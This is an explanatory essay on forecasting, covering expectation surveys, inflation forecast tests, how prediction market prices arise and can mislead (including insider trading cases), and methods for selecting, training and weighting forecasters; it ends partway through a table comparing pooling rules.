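Election pollsters usually ask people how they will vote, but some surveys also ask who they think will win. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2011) compared the two questions using state-by-state US presidential results since 1952. In 77 races, the candidate most respondents planned to vote for was not the one most respondents expected to win. The expected winner won 60 of those races.

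A person's expectation about who will win an election contains more information about the electorate than her own vote does, because it also draws on what she knows of her friends', relatives' and colleagues' views. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that people answer as if they had polled twenty friends.

Suppose 55 percent of voters support candidate A. A randomly chosen voter will say she is voting for A 55 percent of the time. If she instead predicts the winner by counting her own vote and those of twenty friends, and her friends are a random sample of the electorate, she will name A about 68 percent of the time. A survey that asks 25 people how they will vote will therefore show a majority for A about 69 percent of the time, while one that asks them who they expect to win will do so about 97 percent of the time.

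Real friends are less informative than that, because they tend to vote alike and respondents' circles overlap. Rothschild and Wolfers could still make accurate forecasts from the expectations of one party's supporters alone, after correcting for people's tendency to expect their own side to win. A poll of the same people's voting intentions would be useless for forecasting the result.

The advantage shrinks if people take their expectations from the news instead of from their friends. In 2016, most Americans told pollsters that Hillary Clinton would win the presidency. Many of them had seen the same forecasts, so their answers contained much less independent information than you would expect from the number of respondents.

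### Inflation surveys against models

Surveys have predicted inflation well, even though people have no private knowledge of it comparable to their knowledge of their own health. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007) compared three US surveys with statistical models that used past inflation, economic activity or bond yields. The surveys forecast annual inflation more accurately than the models. Even the University of Michigan's survey of ordinary households was only slightly less accurate than the two surveys of professionals.

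Professional forecasters also beat a simple model on a wider set of indicators. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, examined 15,455 sets of forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's survey, which predicted 20 indicators up to four quarters ahead.

| Forecast | Average error, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|
| Best panelist in each set | 15% |
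| Panel's mean or median | about 20% |
| Panelist drawn at random | about 22% |
| Standard model using the indicator's own past | 31% |

Asking one economist at random gained about nine percentage points over the model, and averaging the whole panel added only about two more. The comparison somewhat overstates the economists' skill, since they could read the news while the model used only one series of past figures. Nobody could have counted on getting the 15 percent at the time, because the best panelist can be identified only after the outcome.

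The recent record is worse. In June 2021, the typical household in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise 4.2 percent over the next year, but they rose 9.1 percent. In June 2022, households expected 5.3 percent, and prices rose 3.0 percent. A forecast of unchanged inflation would have been 5.4 percent in 2021 and 9.1 percent in 2022. Households were therefore less accurate than that forecast when inflation was rising and far more accurate when it was about to fall.

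People seem to learn more about inflation when it is high. In randomised experiments, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025, *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*) gave households and firms in several countries information about inflation. As inflation rose, this information changed respondents' expectations less, apparently because they already knew more of it.

Surveys of the same public can differ widely. In May 2025, after the United States announced large import tariffs, the median forecast for inflation over the coming year was 6.6 percent in the Michigan survey and 3.2 percent in the New York Fed's household survey. Seven months later, annual inflation was 2.7 percent. Democrats in the Michigan survey expected far higher inflation than Republicans, which suggests that many answers reflected views of the government as well as of prices.

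### A test for slow forecasts

Forecast errors can reveal whether people react too little or too much to news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) developed a simple test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. Take a panel's average forecast of inflation over a given year, and the average forecast that the panel made for the same year one quarter earlier. The difference is the revision. Once the year is over, subtract the newer forecast from actual inflation to get the error. Repeat this for many quarters and fit a line:

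error = a + b × revision.

If b is zero, the revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. If b is positive, inflation tends to end up further in the direction of the revision, so the panel revised its forecast too little. If b is negative, the panel revised it too much.

For the Philadelphia panel's inflation forecasts, b was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation was on average about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast, leaving aside the constant a.

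A panel of sensible people can produce this result. Suppose each forecaster receives a noisy signal about inflation and moves a fraction G of the way from her old forecast towards it. Across a large panel the noise cancels, so the average forecast moves a fraction G of the way from the old average to the truth. If the old average missed by D, then

revision = G × D
remaining error = (1 − G) × D
b = (1 − G) ÷ G.

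A b of 1.2 implies that G is about 0.45, so the average forecast closes a little under half of the gap each quarter. This can happen without any forecaster making a mistake, because each is right to be cautious about a noisy signal. The noise cancels out across forecasters, but none of them can know this because nobody sees all the signals.

The Federal Reserve's own policymakers gave a vivid example of slow revision. Their median forecasts of inflation in 2022, published each quarter in the *Summary of Economic Projections*, rose every time:

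| Forecast made in | Inflation forecast for 2022 |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 2.6% |
| March 2022 | 4.3% |
| June 2022 | 5.2% |
| September 2022 | 5.4% |
| December 2022 | 5.6% |

The outcome was a little under 6 percent. Some of the increases reflected real news, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Each official's projection also assumes that the Fed follows the policy she thinks best. One year can't establish a pattern, but six increases in a row are what the test implies would follow a large shock.

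### Individuals overreact while the average underreacts

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020) applied the same test to individual forecasters. For most of the economic series, b was negative, which means that the typical forecaster who raised her forecast had raised it too far, even though the panel's average had moved too little.

Both can happen at once. Suppose a forecaster's signal is so noisy that she should move her forecast by only 30 percent of any surprise, but she moves it by 50 percent. If the signal is 2 points above her old forecast, she raises her forecast by 1 point. The outcome will on average be only 0.6 points above her old forecast, so she overshoots by 0.4 points.

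Suppose inflation will be 2 points above everyone's old forecast. Some signals are too high and others too low, but they average 2 points above the old forecast. The average forecast therefore rises by 1 point and is still 1 point too low.

Someone who has only one economist's forecast should therefore discount its latest revision, while someone who has the panel's average should adjust it further in the direction it last moved. The second adjustment relies on panelists having separate information. If they all revised their forecasts after reading the same report, the noise in that report would not cancel out, and the average would overshoot as an individual forecast does.

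### Stock returns

Investors' forecasts of stock market returns tend to point in the wrong direction. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six surveys of investors and company executives, one dating back to the 1960s. The surveys agreed closely with each other, so the answers were not just noise. Respondents expected high returns after the market had risen, but when they were most optimistic, later returns tended to be low.

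This agreement came from a shared habit of extrapolating from recent returns, but a reader who had only the answers could easily find it reassuring.

Senior financial executives were also far too sure of their stock market forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 forecasts that these executives had made over a decade of the US stock market's return over the next year. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the actual return 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. If the forecasts were centred correctly and returns followed a bell curve, the ranges were only a little over a third as wide as they should have been.

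The 13,300 forecasts cover only about ten separate years of returns, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Even so, bad luck is unlikely to explain the executives' poor calibration. Ranges that each had an 80 percent chance of containing the year's return would do so in four or fewer of ten independent years less than 1 percent of the time. The executives widened their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by nearly enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods.

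### What respondents can see

Most of these results depend on what respondents can observe. People know about their own illnesses, their standing at work and their friends' politics, so their answers help predict who will die soon, who will lose a job and which candidate will win. They know much less about how common such events are in general, so the probabilities they give can be far too high or too low even when those probabilities help show who is at higher risk. Respondents were confident but wrong about the stock market, where everyone sees the same past returns.

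The Michigan households do not fit this pattern. They had no special knowledge of inflation, yet in the comparison by Ang, Bekaert and Wei they beat the models and nearly matched the professionals. Inflation was fairly low and stable for most of that period, which made it easier to forecast, but the models had the same advantage. The models may have done worse because they were fitted to the high inflation of the 1970s and took years to adjust when inflation fell, while shoppers could see that prices were rising more slowly. The households' large error in 2021 suggests that seeing current prices helps much less when inflation is about to change.

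## What do prediction markets add, and when do their prices mislead?

The households that expected 4.2 percent inflation in June 2021 lost nothing by being wrong, and someone who knew better could have added only one answer to the survey's average. In a prediction market, she could have traded on what she knew, moving the price and making money.

### From a bet to a price

When one trader pays 30 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens, another pays 70 cents for the opposite contract, which pays one dollar if it does not. The platform holds the dollar until the outcome is known, then gives it to whoever was right. The two prices must add up to one dollar because the two contracts together always pay one dollar.

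Now suppose a third person learns something that makes the event 80 percent likely. She buys the cheapest offers first, which leaves only higher ones, so the price rises. She can expect to profit from buying more until the price reaches 80 cents. Anyone who looks at the price then benefits from what she knows, although she has told nobody.

Her profit comes from the people who sold to her at 30 cents, who lose an average of 50 cents per contract. If they all assumed that an eager buyer must know more than they do, they would refuse to sell, and she would have no reason to look for information. Somebody has to be willing to bet against her, out of overconfidence, loyalty to a team or enjoyment of betting.

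The operator can also provide the other side itself. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, at a price set by a formula. If traders have so far bought Y contracts on the event and N against it, the price in dollars is

price = e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The number b sets how far each purchase moves the price. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting tournament that used this formula with b = 250. Buying 100 contracts in a new market there moved the price from 50 to about 60 percent. If each contract pays one dollar, such a program can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $173, per market, which is in effect what the operator pays for the traders' information.

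Prediction markets depend on outcomes that can be clearly settled. If a contract's rule for deciding the outcome is vague, traders bet partly on how the platform will interpret it, so the price is no longer a forecast of the event alone.

### What a price reveals about beliefs

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), the economist Charles Manski asked what a market price implies about traders' beliefs. He assumed that traders care only about expected profit, take the price as given and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs.

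Such a trader spends her whole budget on the event if she thinks it more likely than the price p, and her whole budget against it if she thinks it less likely. Let s be the share of traders in the first group. With a dollar each, they buy s/p contracts for the event, and the others buy (1 − s)/(1 − p) contracts against it. Every contract needs its opposite, so the two numbers must be equal:

s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), which gives s = p.

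At a price of 0.70, then, 70 percent of traders think the event is more than 70 percent likely, and 30 percent think it is less likely. Nothing else about their beliefs affects the price. The mean belief is lowest if the first group puts the probability barely above 0.70 and the second puts it at zero, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It is highest if the first group is certain the event will happen and the second puts the probability barely below 0.70, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. At any price p, the mean belief lies between p² and 2p − p².

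| Price | Lowest possible mean belief | Highest possible mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.9975 |

Manski points out that the range of possible mean beliefs is narrow when the price is near 0 or 1. This is true in percentage points, but proportions matter for rare events, and at a price of 5 cents the highest possible mean belief is 39 times the lowest.

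Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders rarely stake everything on a small disagreement. In their main model, a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to a rich trader and a poor one. Such a trader buys

wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

contracts. At a price of 50 cents, someone with $100 who believes 60 percent buys 40 contracts, and someone who believes 70 percent buys 80. Purchases and sales must cancel out, and because each trader's purchase is proportional to her distance from the price, they cancel exactly when the price equals the mean belief. If some traders are richer than others, the price is the mean weighted by wealth.

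With other attitudes to risk, the price usually differs only slightly from the mean belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs over a range of ten percentage points, the gap was typically within one point. It was smallest for prices between 20 and 80 cents, and grew as prices neared zero or a dollar or as beliefs became more spread out. They describe Manski's case as the worst case.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with average beliefs in real data. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62 percent of the public thought he was the likelier winner. If traders resembled the public, their mean belief was between 54 and 59 percent under every set of assumptions the two tried, including Manski's. Market prices for American football games were also close to the average probability given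 by entrants in a forecasting contest, which had an average of 1,320 entrants per game.

A recent laboratory test supports the practical conclusion but not the theory behind it. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, gave traders private clues about which of two states was true and grouped them by how much they disliked risk. Attitudes to risk had no significant effect on prices. Prices came closest to the average belief where traders could watch each other's offers, but those traders then moved their beliefs towards the price rather than the truth. The traders with the best clues moved away from the truth. The traders' agreement after trading did not show that they had learned the answer, as with the students in Zurich who saw each other's guesses.

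Most people who consult a prediction market don't need to know what its traders believe. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected early that Manski's argument doesn't address supporters' claim that the price is a good predictor of the event. That claim has to be judged by the markets' track record.

### How accurate the prices have been

The best-known record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade election contracts for real money. *Results from a dozen years of election futures markets research* (Berg, 2008) covers 49 of these markets on 41 elections in 13 countries. Their prices were often more accurate than opinion polls. Many traders were biased towards their own party, but prices stayed accurate because a smaller group of active traders, who set the offers that others accepted, corrected for this bias.

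The comparison somewhat favors the markets, because polls ask people how they would vote now, while traders try to predict the result on election day and can read the polls first. A fairer comparison would be with surveys that ask people who will win, which Rothschild and Wolfers found much more informative than surveys that ask how people intend to vote.

Prices have also done well against human forecasters. In 2003, two mock entrants in the football contest took their probabilities from market prices, one using a real-money market and the other a play-money market. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. Small markets of academics have also had some success at predicting which published behavioural experiments would give the same result when other researchers repeated them.

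But people who enter a market differ from people who answer a survey, and they see different information. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people, researchers have to assign forecasters to methods at random. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes such a test, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 world events over two seasons. Some participants traded in a play-money market, and others stated probabilities in a forecasting poll, alone or in teams.

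In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll answers. The team polls beat the market when the researchers used only recent answers, gave more weight to people with good records and corrected the result for its past tendency to be too cautious. Their advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. The study left out the tournament's top 2 percent of forecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so the polls' success can't be explained by a few exceptional forecasters.

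*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared markets and polls using the same people. The study asked 535 traders to state a probability with each order they placed. The Brier scores on 113 questions, halved here to fit a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
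| Stated beliefs after weighting and adjustment | 0.105 |
| Mean of the price and the adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

The gap between the price and the adjusted beliefs could easily be chance. The evidence for the mean of the two is stronger, because it beat the price on 85 percent of the questions. So traders reported information when asked that their trading had not fully brought into the price, which could not happen in a perfectly efficient market.

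In a later season of the same tournament, Atanasov and his co-authors found that team polls had Brier scores 6 to 10 percent lower than markets, a difference too small to distinguish from luck on 136 questions. That season's market used the automated market maker, while the market in the 2017 paper did not, which may partly explain why the later market did about as well as the polls.

A market seems to be considerably more accurate than a plain average of forecasts, but little or no more accurate than a carefully weighted poll. It is more convenient than the poll because it can start without forecasters' past scores. However, traders in these experiments earned no money for profitable trades. Earlier comparisons found play-money markets about as accurate as real-money ones, but those comparisons mostly covered sport.

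Real-money trading is now much larger than when most of this research took place. Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, had about 450,000 active traders in January 2025 and more than $9 billion in trading volume in 2024, according to Mantovani and Filippin. This volume doesn't guarantee that any single price is reliable, because the platform hosts around ten thousand markets and some attract far more money than others.

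### Overpriced long shots

At racetracks, horses with little chance of winning tend to win even less often than their odds imply. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and the arithmetic of prediction-market contracts is a reason to expect it in those markets too.

Traders with limited money will correct the price of a very unlikely event when it is too low, but leave it alone when it is too high. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 2 cents, and the true probability is 1 percent. Correcting the price means buying the opposite contract for 98 cents, with an expected gain of one cent, or about 1 percent of the stake. If instead the contract costs 1 cent and the true probability is 2 percent, a buyer risks one cent for an expected gain of one cent, a return of 100 percent.

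A small minority can then set the price. Suppose that traders holding 95 percent of the money put an event's probability at 0.1 percent, and the rest put it at 20 percent. Under Manski's assumptions, the price settles at 5 cents, although the mean belief is only 1.1 percent. Reading that price as a probability overstates the traders' average estimate nearly fivefold.

The bias isn't universal. In the football data, prices were further from 50 percent than the average belief was, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz attribute to cautious traders who bet heavily only when they strongly disagree with the price. Dana and colleagues moved their market's prices closer to 0 and 100 percent, which should have improved accuracy if long shots had been overpriced, but it didn't. However, few prices in such tests are below 2 or 3 percent, where traders have the least incentive to correct them.

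### Thin trading and manipulation

A market with few traders may include nobody who knows enough to correct the price. *Prediction markets* (Healy, 2010) found that, in laboratory experiments with small groups and complicated information, an ordinary market did worse than a poll in which people repeatedly revised their answers. This matters for the small markets that some companies run among their own staff.

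An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, helps make prediction markets more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to a market with such a program or one in which people could trade only with each other. Across 147 questions, the market with the program was more accurate. Its advantage was especially clear on questions with few traders and in the first days after a question opened.

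But it does not make a thin market hard to manipulate. Take a one-dollar contract with b = 250 and a true probability of 50 percent. Someone who wants the public to see 60 percent must buy about 101 contracts for $55.80. Those contracts are worth $50.70 on average, so she loses about $5 on average. Whoever moves the price back to 50 percent gains the same amount on average.

How long a manipulated price lasts depends on how much money it takes to move it. In a busy market, moving the price takes thousands of dollars, so other traders can earn just as much by correcting it, and the manipulator has to keep paying to hold it in place. Dana and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that attempts at manipulation usually fail and can even make a market more informative, because they attract people who trade on what they really believe. In a market that nobody watches, the false price can stay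 until the question closes, because few people will do research to earn $5.

The case for markets is therefore weakest where a manipulator gains something outside the market. A campaign or company may decide that a favourable headline is worth even a large trading loss.

### Trading on inside information

Insiders are the best-informed traders a market can have. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction market platforms have courted them, arguing that their bets provide a "signal". The insiders' employers and the authorities view such bets differently.

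In early 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company did not name the employee or disclose the trades, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Polymarket trades are public, though the account holders' identities are not, and the analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, all on events related to OpenAI. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) gives two examples. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its web browser. Another new account bet on Sam Altman's return after the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023, won over $16,000 and then stopped trading.

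These patterns are suspicious but don't amount to proof. Analysts who search thousands of accounts after an event will always find some that guessed right. Thirteen new accounts betting heavily within hours is hard to explain by luck, but the bettors could have been friends of an employee or anyone else who had heard of the launch.

Prosecutors have gone much further in the case of Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer whom they charged with fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026, though his alleged bets had nothing to do with AI. He allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He allegedly looked up Google's unpublished list of the year's most popular searches and bet on it, including a bet that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person, according to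 Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). The charges remain allegations.

If insiders did place the bets before the browser launch, they made the price more accurate for only a few hours, and the public gained very little from learning about a web browser that much sooner. The people on the other side of the trades lost money to someone they had no chance of beating. If outsiders come to expect this, they will stop trading on such questions or demand much better prices, and the market will lose the money that attracts honest research.

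Prediction markets also carry a risk when insiders can affect the outcome, because an employee who has bet that a product will be late has a reason to delay it.

The cases also show that staff know their employer's launch dates and personnel decisions shortly before everyone else, because they or their colleagues make those decisions. This does not mean they can foresee how their technology will behave in five years. OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information to trade on prediction markets, so the price of a contract on the company should leave out much of what its employees know, unless somebody is breaking the rules. Other employers may adopt similar rules. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's note on the Google case, urges companies to check whether their trading policies cover prediction markets.

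### Long horizons

At 4 percent interest, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about 68 cents, today. A contract that pays a dollar in ten years if an event happens should therefore sell for about 68 cents even if the event is certain. A reader who treats that price as a probability would wrongly infer a 32 percent chance that the event won't happen.

The distortion is worse for unlikely events. If an event has a 2 percent chance of happening and a ten-year contract on it trades at 20 cents, a trader who wants to correct the price must pay 80 cents for the opposite contract. That contract has a 98 percent chance of paying a dollar in ten years, and a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so the contract is worth 0.98 × 0.68, or about 66 cents. She should therefore expect to lose about 14 cents in today's money, even though she is right that the price is too high.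 Betting against the event beats a savings account only if the original contract trades above 34 cents, so any price between 2 and 34 cents can persist even when every trader knows it is too high.

Two people can both expect to gain from trading on such terms only if their probabilities differ by more than 48 percentage points. If the buyer of the "yes" contract puts the probability at A and the buyer of the "no" contract puts it at B, the two contracts are together worth 0.68 × (A + 1 − B) dollars to them, and the pair costs a dollar.

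A platform can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the stakes, but traders must still trust it to exist and apply the same rule a decade later. Over a few months there is very little distortion, because at 4 percent annual interest, a dollar due in 100 days is worth about 99 cents today.

### A contract on extinction

A contract that pays one dollar if humanity dies out would have a price of zero whatever people believed about the risk, and paying interest wouldn't change that. Many people would sell the contract, but buyers would be dead when it paid out, so they have no reason to pay anything for it, whether they put the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent or 90 percent.

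A real market might nevertheless show a positive price, because some people buy for fun or hope to resell to others who do. On a ten-year contract that pays no interest, even a trader who was certain of survival would lose more in forgone interest than they gained by selling below 32 cents. The price could therefore stay at 10 cents for years without reflecting the risk or anyone's opinion of it. Contracts on lesser catastrophes have a milder version of this problem, because money, courts and the trading platform may have stopped working by the time the contracts are due to pay out.

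A bet on human extinction can instead pay the pessimist first. Suppose she receives $100 now and promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. With an ordinary loan at 4 percent, she would repay $148 after ten years. By her own estimate, she gains from the bet if she puts the probability of extinction within the decade above 26 percent, since 0.74 × $200 is $148. But someone who just needs cash would accept the same terms, and the lender has to consider whether she will repay. The agreed terms therefore depend on her impatience and her credit as well as on how likely she thinks extinction is.

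## How much is gained by choosing, training and weighting forecasters?

The team polls beat the play-money market only after researchers had weighted and adjusted the answers. The polls came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year.

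### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, 1,593 of whom stated probabilities while the rest traded in prediction markets. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Those who answered enough questions received $150, regardless of their accuracy.

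The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions. Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2 percent of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, in five teams of 12.

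The second-year Brier scores below cover questions that were open for at least a month. They are halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

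In a question's first week, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last.

Training and teamwork caused the gains attributed to them, because forecasters were assigned to each at random. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters who kept working alone. Superforecasters started with better records, but they also had better colleagues and a flattering title, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck alone does not explain their success, since lucky winners would have fallen back towards the average in the second year and the superforecasters did not. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) describes them as "partly discovered and partly created".

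### What the gains amount to

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, estimated gains of about 10 percent each from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, from training, and from teams and markets. The formula for combining the answers added 35 percent over a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added. The project's best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60 percent and the rival university groups by 40 percent. In the third and fourth years, training improved individual scores by only 6 to 7 percent.

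In 86 percent of cases, the project's best forecasts were also on the right side of 50 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the status quo usually held. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Bias, Information, Noise* that it changed in about 19 percent of the tournament's yes-or-no questions that were open for no more than 180 days, so someone who always bet on no change would have been on the right side about 81 percent of the time on those questions.

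Forecasting that base rate of 19 percent every time would have given a Brier score of 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.15. Thirty days before the outcome, untrained people working alone scored 0.21 on average, trained people working alone 0.19, members of trained teams 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08. The typical educated volunteer thus did worse than the constant forecast, though nobody knew the exact base rate in advance. Superforecasters' average score was about half that of the constant forecast.

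Satopää and colleagues also split the forecasters' errors into bias, random noise and missing information. According to their model, training lowered individuals' Brier scores by 7 percent, and 6.2 of those 7 percentage points came from less noise.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Someone who already averages fifty forecasts should therefore gain less from training the forecasters than the improvement in individual scores suggests. Choosing better forecasters does more than reduce noise. About half of the superforecasters' modelled gain over trained teams came from less bias and more information, which averaging ordinary forecasters' predictions can't supply.

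### How far ahead the gains reach

Tetlock's earlier results were much less encouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of states and the growth of emerging markets. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Those who were open to several explanations did better than those who wanted a firm answer.

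The two projects differed in many ways at once, so the tournament doesn't prove that the right methods cure these failings. The experts of 2005 answered anonymously and had nothing to win, while the volunteers competed on public leaderboards and could revise their forecasts as news came in. Many of the experts' predictions were also about events years away, whereas no question in the tournament's first two years stayed open for longer than 418 days. The tournament shows that choosing and training people helps over weeks and months, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain would remain for forecasts ten years ahead.

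Good forecasters are also hard to find when questions resolve far in the future. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of people, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2 percent. They also review other signs of skill for cases where outcomes come too slowly to do this. Past accuracy is the best guide, followed by closeness to the crowd's consensus, then behaviour such as frequent updating, then intelligence and thinking style. Expertise, whether tested, claimed or listed on a résumé, tends to be the weakest guide.

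Forecasters' closeness to the consensus can be measured immediately, which makes it attractive for questions about the distant future. But it can't reveal a shared bias. If most forecasters are wrong in the same direction, the one who is right will rank near the bottom.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", a way to test experts without waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. The organiser asks them about the quantity of interest and also asks calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. For example, an expert might estimate the height of a volcano's dome last March as well as the size of its next eruption. Cooke (2025) reports in *Wisdom or Madness* that panels average 11 experts and 14 calibration questions.

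For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50 percent chance that it lies below the second and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the third. If she is calibrated, 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values should fall into the four intervals these numbers create. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss those shares by at least as much as she did.

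With 20 calibration questions and the usual approximation, the scores look like this:

| True values in the four intervals | Share inside her 90 percent range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | about 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | about 0.0001 |

The model weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Without the informativeness measure, an expert could earn a large weight with ranges that are calibrated but too wide to be useful. The model can also drop experts whose accuracy is below a threshold. Because the accuracy score falls so steeply, one or two experts may end up with nearly all the weight.

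Cooke reports that in 49 studies, the median of the performance-weighted distribution missed the true value by an average of 2.2 times that value, compared with 3.8 times for equal weights. This favours his method, but his paper also shows that the percentage errors are so extreme that their average does not settle down as the data grow, so a few enormous misses could explain the difference.

Researchers mostly disagree about how to test the model on questions that were not used to set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, Robert Clemen (2008) left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the result on the omitted question. He found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the test on that question.

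Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, instead set the weights on 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. Their statistical accuracy was only about 75 percent of that of equal weights, but their ranges were about twice as informative. The better method therefore depends on whether narrower ranges are worth having the true value fall outside them more often, and an engineer who builds a dam for the worst flood may reasonably prefer equal weights.

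Neither kind of weighting makes similar experts on a panel independent of one another. In 40 of his panels, Cooke compared where the true value fell within each expert's distribution and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If their errors were correlated to that degree, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent experts (1 ÷ 0.39). He also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

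### Select crowds

A simpler approach is to rank people by past accuracy and take a plain average of the best few. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) tested this in simulations and on 90 existing datasets, usually with the top five judges. The method did well across a wide range of conditions, while averaging everyone and relying on the single best judge each did well in some conditions and badly in others.

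Averaging five equally good judges already achieves 80 percent of the possible gain from averaging. After that, adding weaker judges may do more harm by lowering average skill than good by cancelling errors. Choosing a select crowd also requires only a rough ranking of judges, so a short track record is less of a problem than it is when setting exact weights. But if all the judges share the same bias, the top five may just be the luckiest.

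### Three ways to pool the same forecasts

Suppose five people put the probability of an event at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The mean is 13.2 percent and the median is 5 percent. A third method is to convert each probability to odds (the probability divided by one minus itself) and take their geometric mean. The odds are roughly 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.111 and 1, and the fifth root of their product is 0.036, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5 percent.

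| Rule | All five forecasts | 0.1% changed to 0.0001% | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

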